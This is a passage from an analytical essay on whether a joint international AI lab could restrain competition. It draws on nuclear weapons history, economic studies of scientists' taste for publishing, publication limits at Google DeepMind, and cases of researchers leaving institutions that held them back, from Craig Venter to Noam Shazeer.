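The scientists could point to China as a real enemy, but pride seems to have motivated them at least as much as fear. The test showed that they could do what the great powers had done, at a time when their programme was far behind on its promises of cheap electricity. Sethna and Ramanna each received one of India's highest civilian honours the next year, and the scientists welcomed the money that followed their success. India took well over a decade to turn the device into reliable weapons, which is odd if the main purpose was to deter a nuclear-armed neighbour. However, the delay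 was largely Gandhi's choice, so it is better evidence of her motives than of the scientists'.

### Scientists who objected

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory asked the government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report, named after their chairman, the Nobel laureate James Franck, argued that other countries would have the bomb within years and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to control such weapons. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. The government's four scientific advisers, who included Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. According to Galison and Bernstein, the same four recommended work on thermonuclear weapons that month.

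Franck had joined the project on the understanding that he could put his views to someone senior before the government used the bomb. Because of this, the report reached Washington, though it is unclear whether the secretary of war read it. A joint lab could write a similar right into its contracts, so that ministers would at least hear from worried researchers as well as enthusiastic ones.

The Chicago scientists also had more time to reflect, because they had finished most of their work while Los Alamos was still preparing the first test. Signing the report did not settle their views permanently. Glenn Seaborg signed it, but in October 1949, when he was the only member to miss the advisory committee's meeting, he wrote that he could not conclude that America should do without a hydrogen bomb.

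Joseph Rotblat's case is the closest to what supporters of a joint lab hope for, because the rival program he feared had ended. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked on the bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left Los Alamos. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience. His 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* describes why his colleagues stayed. Most often, they told him they were curious whether the calculations would prove right, and these scientists wanted to put off debating the use of the bomb until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers.

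Rotblat's experience suggests that researchers who begin work because of a rival may continue after the rival is gone. His case is an imperfect test because the war with Japan was still going on, although Japan was never a serious competitor for the bomb. His departure had no visible effect on the work, partly because security officials made him promise not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues.

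Andrei Sakharov objected to nuclear tests while continuing to design hydrogen bombs. In 1958 he estimated that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually harm about 10,000 people through radiation, and tried to stop the Soviet Union from resuming tests. In July 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev a note opposing another series of tests. Khrushchev told him in front of other scientists and officials to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and in October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb he had helped design, the largest ever tested.

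A year later Sakharov objected to tests that more closely resembled a priority race. By then the Soviet Union had its own second weapons laboratory, and the two laboratories had built similar bombs. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs, published in 1990, that he tried to have only one bomb tested, since the other would add fallout and little military value. The ministry tested both, and he put his head on his desk and wept. Rivalry with America gave the Soviet Union no obvious reason to test two versions of much the same weapon. Rivalry between the two laboratories, which worked for the same ministry, is a more likely explanation.

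Sakharov had more success in 1962, when he urged his minister to consider a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. Western governments had already proposed one, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1963. His suggestion may have helped, but by then the Soviet government had other reasons to want an agreement.

### Whether the pressure comes from the laboratory or the leadership

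Herbert York, Livermore's first director, went on to oversee research at the Pentagon and later became a critic of the arms race. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970) he put much of the blame on scientists and engineers who promoted new weapons by exaggerating foreign threats. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a 1975 article in *Scientific American*, he concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, twenty months after America tested one that an aeroplane could carry. York took this as a sign that America could have waited and sought an agreement without much danger.

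Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, went further in *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982). He thought that new weapons usually began with technicians in the laboratories, and that military commanders then adopted the ideas as their own needs. York and Zuckerman knew the system from inside, so their accounts deserve attention. But part of their job was to judge proposals from enthusiastic scientists, which may have led them to overestimate how often scientists were the source of new weapons.

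In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista tested the idea by comparing the two superpowers, with battlefield nuclear weapons as his main case. He found that American innovation usually began with scientists and officers who saw a technical possibility, gathered allies, promoted it in Congress and the armed services, and won approval from the leadership when a foreign event created an opening. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and rigid management tended to stifle ideas from below. Large changes began when the leadership ordered them, often in reaction to an American weapon.

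The campaign for the hydrogen bomb closely fits his American pattern, with the Soviet test providing the opportunity. Khrushchev's treatment of Sakharov fits his Soviet pattern. Ovchinnikov is a partial exception to the Soviet pattern because the idea came from a scientist, but he was near the top of the Soviet system and could speak to its leaders directly.

Evangelista traced the difference to how the two states were organised. An American scientist whose superiors rejected an idea could try another agency, a senator or the Air Force, as Teller did. A Soviet designer had few people to turn to. MAGIC, with its separate compartments and strict secrecy, would be closer to the Soviet model. Its researchers would find it harder to push for more powerful systems or to warn anybody of dangers, and the pace would depend heavily on the director and the member governments. Forethought's plan, with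 several governments and perhaps several contractors, would give researchers more people to lobby for either purpose.

### Campaigns that failed

Historians remember Teller's campaign because it succeeded. If the Soviet test had come several years later, they might describe him as a physicist who spent two months in two years on a weapon that nobody built. Most rejected proposals leave only a memorandum, which may still be secret, so studying only the famous cases makes scientists look more influential than they were.

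A few projects that weapons scientists wanted but their governments rejected went far enough to leave a record. Livermore designed a nuclear-powered engine for unmanned aircraft, and the prototype passed its first tests in 1964. The Defense Department had no use for the engine and cancelled it a week later. Livermore's scientists also wanted to dig a canal across Central America with nuclear explosions, and they worked on the idea through much of the 1960s until public opposition and doubts about its cost ended it. In the early 1980s Ramanna and his colleagues asked for more nuclear tests, and Indira Gandhi reportedly agreed but changed her mind within a day.

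Successful restraint is even harder to detect. In 1949, Bethe decided not to work on the hydrogen bomb after long talks with his friends Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. Historians know this because he testified about it and kept his letters. A less famous physicist who talked a colleague out of a proposal over lunch would have left no record. A fairer test would track what happened to every proposal made at one laboratory over ten years, but much of the necessary material is still classified.

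All of these programmes also had a foreign rival, which gave the advocates their best argument. A joint lab with worldwide membership would weaken that argument, but researchers in a Western one could still point to China. Even a worldwide lab might not remove the argument, because people can fear a rival they know very little about. When Lawrence and Alvarez warned McMahon in 1949 that the Soviet Union might be ahead, part of their evidence was that the physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements. In fact, Kapitza had fallen out with Beria and lost his institute in 1946, and he was doing experiments in a shed at his country house. Researchers who wanted a joint lab to move faster could similarly warn of a secret project abroad, and the lab's director would find it very hard to prove that none existed.

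## What happens when AI labs restrict publication

Most weapons scientists knew before they took the job that they would not be able to publish, but many AI researchers joined companies that were still fairly open. If a joint lab told them not to publish, they might refuse, or they might accept money, computing power and the respect of colleagues in place of publication. Economists have estimated how much pay other scientists would give up to publish. The reactions of Google DeepMind's staff since 2025 provide some evidence of how AI researchers respond when their employer makes publishing harder.

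### What biologists gave up to publish

If scientists value publishing, a company that allows it should be able to pay them less. This can be hard to see in ordinary salary figures, because employers offer the best scientists both more money and more freedom. Suppose a strong candidate can choose between $100,000 at a firm that allows publishing and $120,000 at one that forbids it, while a weaker candidate's offers are $60,000 and $72,000. Each would give up a sixth of the higher salary to publish. But if the strong candidate chooses to publish and the weaker one takes the money, a salary survey will show the scientist who publishes earning $28,000 more.

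The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same person. A biologist's ability is the same across all their offers, so it cannot explain why one pays more than another. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and looking for a long-term one. He found 66 with more than one offer, and they had 164 offers in total. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it encouraged publishing, and whether the biologist could continue existing projects.

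When Stern compared job offers made to the same person, the jobs that were friendlier to science paid less, even with universities left out, although they seemed to pay more across different people. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) put the discount at roughly 20 per cent for industry jobs that allow publication, which means a firm that forbids it has to pay about 25 per cent more.

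The sample is small, and the discount may not be for publishing alone. Williams (2015) notes in a lecture, *Scientific workforce*, that Stern's measures tended to go together. A firm that let biologists publish often let them continue their own research too, so the biologists may have accepted lower pay partly for the freedom to choose their problems. The discount may also understate the value of publishing to scientists. Publishing can make a company's research more productive, and if the company shares the gain with its scientists, their pay will fall by less than publishing is worth to them.

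Some scientists want to publish mainly because papers help them get their next job. That reason would matter less in a joint lab, because there would be no other frontier employer to impress. It would still matter to anyone who hoped to return to a university.

An average also hides how much scientists differ in the value they place on publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about jobs that allowed publishing and better-paid jobs that did not. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any amount of money. But over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. People who wanted recognition from their peers required more pay to give up publishing, and those who cared more about money required less.

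Candidates from top institutions, and those who rated their own ability highly, also asked for more pay. A joint lab that banned publishing could therefore fill most posts cheaply but struggle to hire the people it most wanted. However, these were students' answers about hypothetical jobs, and students who rate their own ability highly are not always right.

### What AI researchers earned as they published less

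For two decades, AI researchers have been moving from universities to companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked academic papers to American employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019.

The pay gap at the top grew about fivefold, as these figures in 2015 dollars show.

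| Annual pay at the top 1 per cent | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| AI researchers in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The true gap was probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised share options and gains on shares.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry with researchers who moved from one university to another. The two groups' output had followed similar paths before they moved. Three years later, those who joined industry were writing nearly two-thirds fewer papers a year than the second group. They also obtained more than six times as many patents and earned 63 per cent more.

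Most of the 63 per cent premium probably reflects competition among companies for AI researchers' skills, rather than compensation for giving up open credit. Scientists of all kinds who made the same move earned only 23 per cent more than those who stayed in universities, and AI researchers are unlikely to care enough more about publishing to explain the gap. Companies would probably have paid them well even if they had published everything.

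Most of these researchers kept publishing after moving to companies, but the chance that they published anything in a given year fell by about a third. They moved between 2004 and 2018, when some companies published important work, including the 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some researchers may have written fewer papers simply because they no longer needed them for promotion.

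The comparison may miss the people who care most about publishing, because researchers choose where they work. Limiting it to people who changed jobs leaves out those who would never move, but the movers still chose between a company and another university. Some may have chosen a company because they were tired of writing papers. Others may have turned down a company because it would not let them publish, and the records don't show how much it would have had to pay them. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found this kind of sorting among doctoral students. Those who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" and cared more about salary and access to resources.

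A joint lab formed from today's companies would benefit from that sorting, because most of its staff would already have accepted some limits on publishing. A lab that recruited from universities would meet more resistance. But the study is only a rough guide to the frontier companies of 2026, because it ends before ChatGPT appeared and counts every employer outside a university as industry, including hospitals.

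Top pay has since risen much further. Sanders and Schneier mention that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years. Nobody knows whether the amount researchers give up to publish rises in proportion to their pay. If it does, someone earning $1.94 million would give up about $390,000 a year, almost exactly what the best-paid academics earned in total, and many people would probably rather have the money than publish.

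### How Google DeepMind limited publication

Companies had begun to retreat from academic conferences before Google DeepMind tightened its rules. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers at five AI conferences with an author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024. Growth in the number of academic papers could explain part of the fall. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) suggests that large companies may be moving to their own channels, such as their websites, because they no longer need the leading conferences to attract citations.

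In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind wanted to keep competitors from using its research, but said it was still committed to publishing.

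Researchers said DeepMind had also held back papers that showed Google's models performing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Suppose a lab embargoes a paper for six months, and rivals would publish the same result at a rate of one a year. The rivals then have a 39 per cent chance of publishing first. If being scooped reduces a paper's citations by 21 per cent, as it did for the biologists Hill and Stein studied, the embargo reduces them by about 8 per cent on average. Researchers who expect to lose 59 per cent if scooped, as those biologists did, would expect the embargo to reduce their citations by 23 per cent on average. An embargo can therefore cause more resentment than the actual loss of credit would justify.

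According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises the Financial Times report, some staff called being unable to publish a "career killer", and some left because of it. This is the most direct evidence that publication limits drive AI researchers away, but it comes from a handful of people who chose to speak to a reporter.

Hiring figures are less direct evidence. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, gave Fortune estimates of how many researchers and engineers joined and left each lab. DeepMind hired about 12 for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive.

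Many other things changed over the same three years. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), employees blamed the departures on rivals' offers, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. They also described exhaustion and anger over military contracts. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* adds that many researchers were frustrated by their limited access to Google's own chips. The ratio can also fall because a lab hires fewer people, even if departures don't increase.

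The destinations of people who left DeepMind suggest that publication was seldom their main reason for leaving. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. All three also compete at the frontier, and Anthropic and OpenAI keep much of their own research private. A researcher who wanted above all to publish would have had more reason to join a university.

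Researchers who complain about publication restrictions may also be unhappy about losing control of their work. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." A joint lab might still disappoint those people if it let them publish everything but chose all their projects.

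Frontier companies were still withholding information in late 2026. Anthropic redacted METR's October report to avoid helping competitors, which was also the purpose of DeepMind's embargo. Bratton's *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* describes an effort by the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski to encourage academics to publish openly, in response to frontier companies publishing less as they race one another.

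Less publication may slow AI, because other developers cannot build on methods they have never seen. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned of this when the Financial Times story appeared, though startups have an interest in seeing DeepMind's research. A merger of AI companies would have the opposite effect if all their researchers could then read one another's private work.

### Credit without a paper

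AI researchers have other ways to earn public credit. They can lead a product launch or beat rivals on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They can also announce results on X, where companies let them post fairly freely, according to Curi. A dispute in July 2025 showed how competitive these announcements can be.

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Each scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Only 67 of the 630 students did as well, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google had entered officially, and the olympiad's examiners marked its answers. OpenAI tested its model separately and had three former medallists mark the proofs.

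Alexander Wei, who had led OpenAI's work, posted its result on X on Saturday 19 July. Google waited until Monday to announce its own. Demis Hassabis said the olympiad's board had asked all AI labs to hold their results until experts had verified them and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony. In a statement that Willison reproduced on his blog, Brown said OpenAI had done so and had posted at about 1 a.m. in California, or 6 p.m. in eastern Australia.

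Both accounts could be true. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, says that the companies working with the organisers met them on 16 July and agreed to wait until at least 28 July. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that some people said the required wait was a week and others said ten days. OpenAI had earlier turned down an invitation to a version of the contest that used computer-checked proofs, and was not part of the later arrangement. OpenAI might have learned of the request to wait if it had asked more people. Google received permission to announce early.

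The two companies' scores were identical, but the two-day lead mattered to both. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI took most of the attention. The dispute suggests that the wish to be first can make companies less patient with outside checks, since OpenAI announced its score without the official marking that Google waited for. It is not evidence that either company built its model faster, because it concerned when to announce a finished result.

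The announcement also brought credit to individuals. Wei thanked colleagues by name, and Brown wrote that Wei "took a research idea few believed in" and made it work. Neither explained the idea in detail. Wei mentioned advances in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and in giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. Unlike the scientists in Oldenburg's exchange, Wei received public credit while OpenAI kept most of the method secret.

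Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said he would not comment on any company's self-reported competition results unless it had disclosed its testing methods in advance. He argued that a score means little if nobody knows how much time or help the model had, or how many failed attempts its makers discarded. Researchers who want the respect of people like Tao therefore still have reason to be open, or at least to accept independent marking.

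### Which channels a joint lab could close

Papers would be the easiest channel for a joint lab to close, because publication takes weeks or months and a manager can stop it at many points. Sauermann and Roach suggest in *The Price of Silence* that patents, which name their inventors, could increasingly replace papers for scientists who want recognition from their peers. But patents also describe inventions to the public, so a secret lab would have to do without most of them.

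Posts on X are harder to stop. Managers could forbid them, but a researcher can write one in a minute, under a false name if needed, and has to reveal only the result to claim priority. The lab could reduce the temptation by announcing results promptly and naming the people responsible. But that public credit would reward finishing first, which would give the lab's own teams a reason to race for the next announcement.

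Governments that paid for the lab would probably not let it stop launching products and publishing benchmark results, since they would want visible results for their money. The lab could announce these without naming anyone, much as companies can take credit when a model proves a theorem. Colleagues would still know who did the work, and some of them would tell journalists. A classified journal would make the same people better known inside the lab.

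A merger would end the contest between companies to announce first, but two teams in the merged lab could still each want their own model chosen for the launch. Independent examiners could help, as they did for Google at the olympiad. They could test both models before a joint announcement like the one ATLAS and CMS made, without needing to see how either model worked.

Most researchers at today's frontier companies would probably accept a ban on publishing if the other rewards were good enough, since many have already accepted something close to one. These rewards have included very high pay and the freedom to boast in public. A secret joint lab on a government budget might offer neither, and even under the European plan for a CERN for AI, the best researchers would earn far less than they do at companies. Letting researchers publish under their own names after a delay might then be the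 cheapest way to keep the best of them. If the lab could not safely release its newest methods, it could start with older ones and with research on flaws in its models.

A joint lab would need to protect research on faults from its own managers. It would have no competitor to hide its weaknesses from, but its directors and ministers might still find them embarrassing. If they held back a paper on a flaw, there would be no rival lab to find the flaw and publish it.

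## When researchers leave because they are held back

A lab that makes its researchers wait may lose the most ambitious ones to an employer that doesn't. If they continue the same work there, the lab's caution will have delayed it very little, and the lab may speed up to compete with its new rival. Any company that slows down alone faces this problem, and so would a joint lab that could not stop people from setting up their own labs. In the late 1990s, one biologist's departure turned a public project into a race. But researchers leave for many reasons, some never find the means to continue their work, and their former colleagues do not always speed up in response.

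### Craig Venter and the human genome

The Human Genome Project was in some ways an open joint lab. Starting in 1990, the American government, joined by other countries and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid a group of laboratories to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. The laboratories divided up the chromosomes, and from 1996 they put new stretches of sequence online within a day.

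Craig Venter worked at the NIH, which ran much of the Human Genome Project. In 1991 he described a fast way to find genes by reading short fragments of the genes active in a cell. The project's leaders would not fund a large programme built on this method, and in 1992 he left to run a non-profit institute with private money. He then tried shotgun sequencing, which breaks a whole genome into random pieces, reads them and uses a computer to fit them together. NIH reviewers turned down his application to use it on a bacterium because they thought it would fail. His institute went ahead, and in 1995 it published the bacterium's genome, the first complete genome of a free-living organism.

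In May 1998 Venter announced that he would do the same for the human genome in three years, for about $300 million. His new company, soon named Celera, belonged to Perkin-Elmer, which made the fastest sequencing machines. Within days the Wellcome Trust promised its own sequencing centre another £110 million. That autumn the public project's leaders moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft, due in 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft forward to the spring of 2000. Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American side of the public project, announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public version still had more than 100,000 gaps, and the laboratories did not finish it until April 2003.

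The new schedule had other causes besides Celera. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran two of the largest public centres, had proposed a faster and rougher plan in the mid-1990s, and Perkin-Elmer sold its new machines to both sides. The public scientists also feared that Celera would patent genes or charge for the data, so priority was not their only concern. Still, these scientists, who had public money and nothing to sell, started racing because someone outside might finish first. The project had gone years without adopting Sulston and Waterston's plan, but its leaders chose a very similar one within months of Venter's announcement.

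A much weaker outsider than Celera could have a similar effect. In the simple race model, extra effort by a joint lab without rivals is worth about 0.25V, where V is the prize for being first. If some of its researchers leave and start a company with an eighth of the lab's chance of success each year, the return to the lab's effort rises by about 60 per cent, to 0.40V, because the lab could now lose the prize altogether instead of just getting it later.

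Venter gave up his government job and lost the goodwill of many colleagues when he left. Celera removed him as president in January 2002, when it turned from selling data to developing drugs. But by then he had shared a White House announcement with the head of the public project and become one of the best-known scientists in the world. Ambitious researchers in a joint lab would probably find his example encouraging.

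### Martin Cline and gene therapy

In 1979 Martin Cline, who headed the blood and cancer division at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked the university to let him try gene therapy. He wanted to take bone marrow from patients with an inherited blood disease, add working copies of the faulty gene and put the marrow back. The university spent more than a year considering his request. In July 1980, before it had answered, Cline treated one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples. UCLA turned him down the same month and told him to do more animal experiments first.

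The hospital in Jerusalem had given permission on the understanding that Cline would not use recombinant DNA. He used it anyway because, he later said, he thought it would make the genes more likely to work. The treatment did the patients no detectable good or harm. After the Los Angeles Times broke the story that October, Cline resigned as head of his division. The NIH took away some of his grants and for three years required him to get special approval for any work with patients or recombinant DNA.

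Cline had clearly been held back, and he went elsewhere without waiting for an answer. But nobody raced to catch up with him, and the first approved trial of gene therapy did not begin until 1990, probably in large part because he failed. If one of his patients had recovered, other researchers would have had a result to match, and American committees would have come under pressure to let them try.

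The punishment hurt Cline because he came home and wanted to continue at UCLA with NIH money, so the two institutions he had defied could still damage his career. Venter had his own backers by 1998 and had broken no rules, so his critics could do little except compete. A researcher who resigned from a joint lab for good would be in Venter's position, unless the lab's member governments also controlled the jobs and money outside it.

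### The chatbot that Google would not release

Noam Shazeer's first departure from Google is the clearest case in AI of a researcher leaving because he was held back. Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, helped his colleague Daniel De Freitas build a chatbot that was popular inside the company. Google's executives refused to release it because of concerns about safety and fairness, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. In 2021 the two men left to found Character.AI. Shazeer told a16z, an investment firm that backed the new company, that there was "just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", so they decided to start their own and "maximally accelerate".

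Character.AI released chatbots, so Google's caution did not keep such products from the public. Character.AI has since settled several lawsuits over teenage suicides linked to its chatbots, according to Futurism.

Character.AI was much less successful as a competitor at the frontier. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that it raised $193 million to develop "personalized superintelligence". By 2024 it was struggling to pay for its models. Google then licensed its technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and hired back Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their team. Character.AI stopped building its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama. Cline's employer had punished him for going elsewhere. Shazeer, by contrast, is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal that brought him back to Google, according to Kahn (2026) in *Defections from Google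 DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*.

Shazeer's departure did not restart the race by itself. Kahn dates Google's change of pace to November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which looked like a threat to Google's search business. OpenAI already existed when Shazeer left, and it had built its models on the transformer, which he and his colleagues had published at Google. Google would probably have hurried just as much if he had stayed.

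Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. In his public statement, quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), he called it "a difficult decision to move on" and gave no reason. Money might explain it, since OpenAI was preparing to go public, but Kahn thinks this unlikely for someone already so rich. Current and former employees described Google DeepMind to Kahn as bureaucratic and highly averse to risk. An anonymous memo attributed to Shazeer had made the same complaint before he left the first time. He may therefore have felt held back again. He may equally have wanted more computing power or a better chance of being at the leading company. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists both among the things top researchers weigh. His second departure also took him to an existing rival and did not create a new one.

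### Why the founders of new labs left

Founders of the labs that opened in 2025 and 2026 have mostly said they wanted to try another approach. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since 1999, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals to start Discovery Loop. *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* (Kumar, 2026) reports that they plan to automate scientific research by having AI run thousands of experiments at once. The founders said AI should "go beyond answering questions" and start making discoveries, and that they wanted to deliver the benefits "far sooner". They are also interested in AI that helps to build better AI. They seem to have left on good terms, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of their investors. They probably didn't leave because Google had blocked a project, although Alphabet may have preferred a stake in their company to losing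 them entirely.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to build systems that "understand the physical world". He had long argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending heavily on them. The disagreement was about approach, but it came close to Meta holding him back. He later told the Financial Times that you don't tell "a researcher like me what to do".

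David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. In a 2025 essay with Richard Sutton, he had argued that AI would surpass people by "learning predominantly from experience" instead of from human writing. The essay does not explain why he left, but he could reasonably have wanted a whole company to pursue the approach it describes.

It is less clear whether Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, left OpenAI because she was held back. When she resigned as chief technology officer in September 2024, she said that she wanted "time and space to do my own exploration". The most natural reading is that she wanted to try another approach, but someone leaving for almost any reason could say the same.

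These statements probably overstate how often people leave to try a new idea. Founders have to persuade investors that their company has a new idea, and few would admit to them that they left for the money. Founders also have little to gain by criticising a former employer who might become an investor or a customer. Someone who left because safety tests were too slow would have even more reason to keep quiet. The lack of founders who openly blame safety rules is therefore only weak evidence that such rules drive few people away.

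Alarm about safety was also part of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and they built one of the strongest companies at the frontier. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that this sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left about three months before writing the letter, no longer confident that the company made the world better off. According to the letter, employees who trust Anthropic more than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify compromises on safety. Researchers who leave a lab because it is too reckless may therefore do more to restart a race than those who leave because it is too slow, if they found a rival instead of leaving the industry like Jacob Coxon.

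### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to slow down in late 2026 is a test of whether restraint drives staff away. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In the preceding months, it had indefinitely reassigned dozens of their colleagues in the same way.

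Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). For the same reason, an employee who didn't want to wait could find work at a company with nearly equal models.

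By 5 December nobody had publicly resigned over the delay or the transfers, but this is almost no evidence either way. If 10 per cent of such employees leave in a normal year, there is an 87 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 100 leaves in any given five days. If the transfers tripled the rate, the chance would still be 66 per cent. Researchers also need time to find another job, and many would wait to see whether training began in January. Over a full year, the two rates would mean about 10 departures or about 30, a difference that would be much easier to detect.

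The staff who moved also had unusually good reasons to stay at Anthropic. The company had listed its shares only eleven days before the announcement. The price rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, although newly listed shares often swing widely. Employees at technology companies usually receive their shares over several years and forfeit any they have not yet received if they leave, so those who disliked the transfer might stay for the money.

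Anthropic let smaller experiments continue, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. For a researcher who cares mainly about how fast the whole field advances, a six-week delay at one company changes little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A researcher who wants Anthropic to be first loses much more, because six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead.

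Restraint can also attract people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei says this while recruiting, but Zarkesh, a critic who has left, thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic people and says few of them leave.

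If both are right, Anthropic is a poor test of how other researchers would react to a delay, because people who would hate one are less likely to work there. Its restraint might also lead ambitious people who would once have applied to go straight to a company with fewer limits, and they would not be counted among its departures. The most cautious researchers would then gather at the most cautious labs, leaving those in the greatest hurry to work together elsewhere.

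In June, Google's shares fell by more than 5 per cent on the Monday after Shazeer and John Jumper announced that they were leaving. A chief executive who expects investors to react like that will hesitate to hold back a famous researcher, and may give way before the researcher threatens to leave. This would be another harm from competition for talent that wouldn't show up in a count of resignations. A joint lab would have no share price, but ministers might be just as alarmed to lose a Nobel laureate.

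A better test would follow the transferred staff for at least a year, compare them with similar colleagues who stayed in capabilities research, and separate people moved against their wishes from those who volunteered. If those moved against their wishes left more often, and mostly to do pretraining at OpenAI or Google, that would be good evidence that restraint at one company sends researchers to its rivals. It would not be evidence of this if they retired or left to work on safety elsewhere.

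### What a leaver needs

A researcher who wants to continue frontier work after leaving needs computing power, money, colleagues and a place where the work is legal. Researchers who leave today can usually find all four, at least for a while. A joint lab backed by governments could block their access to some of these much more easily than to others.

Computing power is the easiest to deny, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and an amount of electricity that is hard to hide. New labs already struggle to get enough of it. Character.AI gave up building its own models even though nobody had forbidden it to. Ashish Vaswani, another inventor of the transformer, co-founded a startup called Essential AI, and in June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia hired its team. Even without a ban, many of the people who leave large companies end up working for one again. If governments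 capped outsiders' computing power, as in the MAGIC proposal, starting a rival would be much harder.

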